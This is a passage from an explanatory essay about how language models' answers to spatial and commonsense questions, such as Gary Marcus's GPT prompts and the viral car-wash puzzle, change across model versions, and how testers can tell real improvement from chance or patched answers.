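| Reword the question | The answer stays about the same | The answer stays about the same | The answer may change with the phrase |
| Correct the city's position | All its distances change to match | Other cities in its region may move too | Only answers close to the corrected statement change |
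| Describe invented places | Errors depend on the layout | Cities shift towards their region's position | Answers are little better than guesses |

The second column comes closest to Stevens and Coupe's account of people, and it also fits Llama-2 fairly well. The largest Llama-2 model got only 7% of the misleading directions right. When Barenholtz decoded positions from a smaller model, most of the accuracy came from identifying the right country.

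Only wrong answers help to tell these patterns apart, because correct distances fit together on a map even if a model has memorised each one separately. The tester also has to ask each question many times, because a system that reads its map imprecisely will give scattered answers, like those of a system with no map. If the errors are random, they should average out and leave a consistent position.

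Fulman and colleagues repeated their questions, but no city appeared in more than three questions, and each answer was a single compass direction. That is too little information to work out where GPT-4 would have placed Philadelphia, so we can't tell from their results whether it had a distorted map or a set of facts about regions.

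## Why the errors change from one model generation to the next

Many of the errors described so far come from models that developers have since replaced. Defenders of language models say that each new generation stops making some of these mistakes. Critics reply that newer models improve only on the famous examples and still have the underlying weakness. Both sides have argued their case using one set of questions that people put to OpenAI's models over three years.

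### The same questions from GPT-2 to GPT-4

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly, several of them about places. One described someone who left their keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-2 put the keys in "a little tower in England somewhere". Another began "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", and GPT-2 added "Creole", although it could supply "Greek" for Athens. Later that year, Marcus and Davis tried about 80 new prompts on the larger GPT-3, almost all of them at two settings. They counted 71 of its 157 replies, or 45%, as successes.

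Scott Alexander reran some of the failures on an updated GPT-3 in June 2022, for a post called *My Bet*. The model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marks the answers. For each of these, Alexander also tried a similar prompt, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples to the training data. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave the new version 4.5 points. He concluded that the failures Marcus collects tend to disappear within a year or two, so they can't show a permanent limit, though he allowed that one might exist.

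Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran the whole set and found 40 successes in 80 (50%). The sampling error on the difference from 45% is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the gain. They agreed that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also missed some questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. When the question was how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3's answer was seven in 2020 and five in 2022.

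Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of answering any question correctly. Anyone who retests six of its failures will get 2.7 correct answers on average, even if the model hasn't changed. The real effect was probably smaller, since some prompts are harder than others. Still, the two reruns gave different results on one of the six prompts, about adding grape juice to cranberry juice. Alexander got a correct reply, while Davis and Marcus got one they marked as flawed.

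Davis and Marcus also filtered their prompts before the 2020 test. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, then dropped the ones it handled sensibly and kept no record of them. Their 45% figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed on questions of this kind.

Some of the 80 prompts depended on where things were or whether they would fit, and the 2022 version of GPT-3 had mixed results on them. It correctly suggested turning a dining table sideways to get it through a doorway and finding a bigger box for a plate that was too large. In one prompt it failed, a hotel keeper says that the bridge is in Newport, to the north, and that a walker who reaches Gloucester has gone too far. The walker then arrives in Gloucester, and GPT-3 recommends continuing north.

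Marcus argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that GPT-3 gave better answers because it had larger collections of text to imitate, and that there had been "zero qualitative change." He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find such failures.

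So the two men largely agreed about what GPT-4 would do but disagreed about what its remaining failures would mean. Marcus's prediction of new failures is hard to prove wrong, because anyone who tries enough questions can find one that an imperfect system fails. It takes two attempts on average to find a failure in a model that is right half the time, and 100 if the model is right 99% of the time. Readers can't tell these two models apart from a list of failures unless the list also gives the number of attempts.

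GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these questions. The poster then reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another commenter pointed out that web pages about these prompts mostly repeat GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them wouldn't have learned the right ones. That reply works if GPT-4 only came across those pages in training, but not if someone deliberately wrote corrected answers for it. Marcus complained that year that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't explain its successes or predict its failures.

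The LessWrong post also challenged Marcus to write prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish, most of which would do the same to GPT-5. This is a fairer test than the bet, because anyone who claims that a limit is permanent should be able to predict which questions will stay hard.

### Gains and reversals in 2026

Results on the car wash question have changed less consistently across models than results on Marcus's prompts. When Wunderlich tested it in February 2026, GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in none. His company has since asked the question again, once per model. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that offered only the two options, 15 of 29 models chose drive. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, which let the models answer freely and included newer ones, 12 of 34 did. A dash in the table means the model wasn't part of that test.

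| Model | February, ten runs | Later poll, two options | Later poll, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 right | Drive | Drive |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 right | – | Walk |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 right | – | Walk |
| GPT-5.4 | – | Drive | Walk |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | Drive |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 right | Drive | Walk |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 right | Drive | Drive |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | Walk |

Sixteen models clearly appear in both later polls, and five of them answered differently in the two. All five chose "drive" when they had two options and "walk" when they could answer freely. If the format made no difference, five changes would all go the same way only about 6% of the time, so the format probably mattered. One of the five was Grok 4, which had answered correctly ten times out of ten in February.

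Newer models have made clearer progress at drawing floor plans. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, from May 2026, an AI agent draws a plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs. Each agent works through 50 apartments and can keep notes from one to the next. A score of 0 corresponds to random plans and 1 to perfect ones. GPT-5.5, the best model at launch, scored 0.362. By October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score.

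The tie is less impressive than it sounds. The human score comes from only 12 of the apartments. Half of a model's score depends on which rooms connect to which, and most of the rest on the number of rooms and doors. A mirror image of the correct plan loses no points. Gemini 4 Carbon can therefore work out the connections in an apartment about as well as the people tested, but its score doesn't depend on whether it knows distances, such as the length of a corridor.

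Progress within each family was also uneven:

| Family | Scores in order of version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 0.245, 4.8: 0.145, 5: 0.304, 5.5: 0.512 |
| Gemini Flash | 3: 0.000, 3.5: 0.336, 3.6: 0.312, 3.8: 0.386 |
| GPT | 5.4: 0.271, 5.5: 0.362, 5.6 Sol: 0.336, 6 Sol: 0.369 |

*SpaceCast-Bench*, a test from Zhejiang University, comes closer to testing for a world model in LeCun's sense, a system that predicts the result of an action. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) show a model photographs of a real room, describe a change such as moving a piece of furniture, and ask how things would then be arranged, without showing the changed room. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. It got about 67% right when nothing moved, 45% when one object moved, and 69% when the whole layout turned. The test did not include Gemini 4,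 GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which lead Blueprint-Bench 2, so 58.0% may well understate what the best current models can do.

On Blueprint-Bench 2, Gemini 3 Flash did no better than random plans, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.336. On SpaceCast-Bench, the two versions scored 56.7% and 58.0%, a gap that sampling error could explain. A generally better grasp of space should have raised both scores. Blueprint-Bench 2 also requires an agent to produce a floor plan in a strict format, so the older version may have failed at that rather than at the spatial reasoning.

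### How much of the change is chance

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an old model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and a new one with probability $q$. If the runs are independent, the chance that the two models disagree on a single run is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If two models each independently answer a question correctly 70% of the time, one will be right and the other wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, even though neither is better. In half of these cases, the newer model seems to have learned the answer, and in the other half it seems to have lost it. Asking the older model twice would produce just as many changes.

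| Success rate of both models | Chance that they disagree on one run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

A real improvement can look like a decline. If the new model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the old one 70%, there is a 14% chance that, in one run of each, the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. One screenshot from each version is therefore almost worthless as evidence of change, unless both models are very reliable.

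Ten runs are much better. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the same success rate, a gap as large as seven successes to none would occur only about three times in 1,000, so the decline was almost certainly real under Wunderlich's conditions. But GPT-5.1 might still answer correctly some of the time, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. A tester needs about 60 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a 70% success rate from a 90% one.

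Repeating one question also tells us only about that question. Two models that each get 70% of a large test set right may fail the same questions, or they may fail entirely different ones, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 60% of the set. A new model can therefore get the same score as the old one even if many of its answers have changed.

### Answers that an update turned from right to wrong

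Researchers call an answer that was right in the old version and wrong in the new one a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures how common they are among the questions that the old model got right:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong}}{\text{questions the old model got right}}$$

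The study had each model always pick the most probable next token, which removes sampling randomness and makes the answers reproducible. Even so, a small change in the model can flip an answer. If an update lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the model will go from always right to always wrong on that question.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such changes in another field, where language models grade how well documents match a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly. With a different prompt, this rate was much higher for nearly all the model families in the study. So whether a newer model gets wrong what an older one got right can depend on the prompt, as the car wash polls also suggest.

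*MUSCLE* (2024) reports that some answers flipped from right to wrong in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and that more flipped when the overall gain was small. This is partly arithmetic, because if the new model scores 95%, at most 5% of all answers can have flipped this way, but if it scores 72%, up to 28% can have.

Some new errors seem to be avoidable side effects of training. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), researchers trained text classifiers on additional examples. Accuracy rose, but some answers that had been correct became wrong. Combining the parameters of the old and new versions cut the number of these new errors by up to a factor of three and kept the gain in accuracy.

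*FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes such flips from forgetting, in which a model loses older knowledge while learning from new data. For example, a model that had forgotten where Toronto is should do worse on every question about Toronto. If a model fails only one of those questions, it has more likely changed how it answers that question. None of these studies tested distance questions, and nobody seems to have compared successive models this way.

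### Possible causes

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in several ways, and developers rarely say which. But different changes would fix different kinds of errors, so the errors offer some clues about what changed.

More text about places can supply missing facts. This would explain why GPT-2 gave the right language for Athens but not for Mykonos, while the updated GPT-3 gave Greek for Mykonos and German for Hamburg. GPT-3 was also much larger, which could have helped it retain facts about less famous places. Neither change would help much with the car wash question, since even models that fail it have learned that a car has to be at the car wash.

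Longer reasoning can help a model use what it has learned. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing versions of a model that differ mainly in how much they reason. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. The later poll found the same contrast in Grok 4.20. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings. If OpenAI reduced how much its models reason by default after GPT-5, that alone could have caused the drop from seven correct answers to none, even if the models knew just as much. He did not vary the setting, so his results can't confirm this.

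More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right in February, while Sonar Pro was right four times. On SpaceCast-Bench, chain of thought made Qwen3.7-Plus better at predicting the effect of turning the whole room but worse at the other tasks. It had the opposite effect on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

Better vision could raise a model's scores on tests with photographs without improving its spatial reasoning. When Hongxing Li and colleagues gave models a written description of the room's 3D layout along with the photographs, the proprietary models' scores rose by 30.7 points on average. Those models had evidently been losing many points because they couldn't recover the layout from the photographs, so a new version that improved only in vision could gain many of those points.

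Tools can improve a chatbot's answers even if the language model behind it stays the same. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored 99.3% with a map database. But the model has to call the tools. Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 with a mathematics plug-in and a code interpreter, and noted that it often didn't use them. A later version could seem to have learned geometry just because it calls its tools more often.

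A model can also improve because the puzzle and its answer have been published. In February, when Sonar Pro chose drive, it argued from calories and emissions. In the later polls, it explained that the car has to be there, called the puzzle the "car wash test" and cited the figure from Wunderlich's article that 71.5% of people chose drive. Its replies contain numbered references, so it had most likely found the article through a web search. Publication doesn't explain why five models were right every time in February, because Wunderlich tested them in the same month that the question went viral, which was too soon for a developer to have trained a new model on it. Publicity also doesn't guarantee that later models will answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and still recommended walking.

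Developers also change how models interpret users. The early GPT models mainly continued a text, and the best continuation of a puzzle isn't always its answer. Alexander noticed that the updated GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which is reasonable because people in New Jersey seldom mention that they speak English. When he wrote instead that someone grew up in Trenton and asked for their first language, the model said English. On the pub prompt, GPT-3 at first put the keys in a purse, but when he asked it directly where keys left on a table in a bar would be, it said on the table. If rewording can fix these errors within one model, training a new model to treat prompts as questions could fix them too, without adding any knowledge of places.

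Such a change can also work the other way. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the user would obviously have to drive through an automatic car wash, but should walk if the plan was to use a self-service bay or buy supplies. The answer included the requirement that the car be there, then set it aside by reading the question differently. A self-service bay needs the car too.

The drop after GPT-5 could plausibly come from a change in default reasoning, a change in how the model interprets such questions, or a side effect of other training. OpenAI could test intermediate versions of the model to separate these explanations, and outsiders could at least repeat the question at each available level of reasoning.

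### A map or a patch

When a later model of the same type answers a question correctly, it refutes the claim that such models can't answer it. Marcus's broader claim, that language models are "inherently weak" at understanding the physical world, could still be true even if later models correctly answer a few questions that earlier ones missed. The improvement can come from a patch, which fixes the answers to one question and others much like it, or from a better internal map, which should help with many different questions.

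Hongxing Li and colleagues measured how well one such repair carried over to other tests. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions generated by the same program as their test but set in other rooms. Its score on their test rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. On six other tests of spatial reasoning and physical events, its average rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, and on one of them, MindCube, its score fell slightly. They describe these gains as transferable, and a small part of the improvement did transfer, but most of it seems specific to their kind of question.

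They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which raised its average on the other six tests by 4.2 points, almost as much as the first method had. On their own test, SpaceCast-Bench, it gained only 3.7 points, far less than with the first method. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the first method had taught the model far more about space.

To tell whether a new model has a better internal map or has only had known errors patched, testers need questions that the developer can't have anticipated. Suppose that an old model says Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, and a new one correctly says it is south. Testers could then ask whether Toronto is north of Seattle (it is south) and whether Calgary is north of Denver (it is). The table lists some possible reasons for the change and what each would predict.

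| Why the new model says "south" | The same question, many times | Is Toronto north of Seattle? | Is Calgary north of Denver? | Distances from Toronto to small towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Sometimes wrong | No better than before | Still right | No better than before |
| A memorised answer | Right | No better than before | Still right | No better than before |
| A habit of giving the surprising answer | Right | Right | Now wrong | No better than before |
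| A more accurate position for Toronto | Right | Right | Still right | More accurate |

Running a question several times and trying new variants of it can show whether a model got it right by luck or memorised the answer. The Calgary question is a matched item, meaning that it looks like the Toronto question but has the opposite answer, so a model that has only learned to distrust the obvious choice will get it wrong. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card tests for the same habit in the viral puzzle.

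Changing one part of a question at a time can also show what a model's answer depends on. When Yubo Li and colleagues removed or contradicted the distance in the car wash question, all seven models they tested moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. If a later model answers correctly and its answer depends on the purpose, it has improved at the part of the problem that earlier models got wrong. If its answer still depends on the distance, it may just have a stronger general preference for driving, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

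The last column of the table guards against mistaking a very large patch for a map. A developer could compute the directions between thousands of pairs of cities and train a model on all of them. The model would then do well on new pairs, but it might not have learned anything it could use for distances. Park's network similarly learned distances to its invented cities but couldn't use them for other tasks. Improvement on a kind of question that the new training didn't cover is therefore better evidence of a map than any number of correct answers to the kind it did cover.

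Davis and Marcus published all their prompts and GPT-3's replies, so Alexander could check them, but any developer could also train on them. Distance questions can avoid this problem because a program can draw new pairs of places from a list of coordinates each time a model comes out and compute the correct answers. A tester can publish the program and still compare generations fairly by keeping each new set of questions private until after the test and giving old and new models the same questions, prompt, and access to tools.
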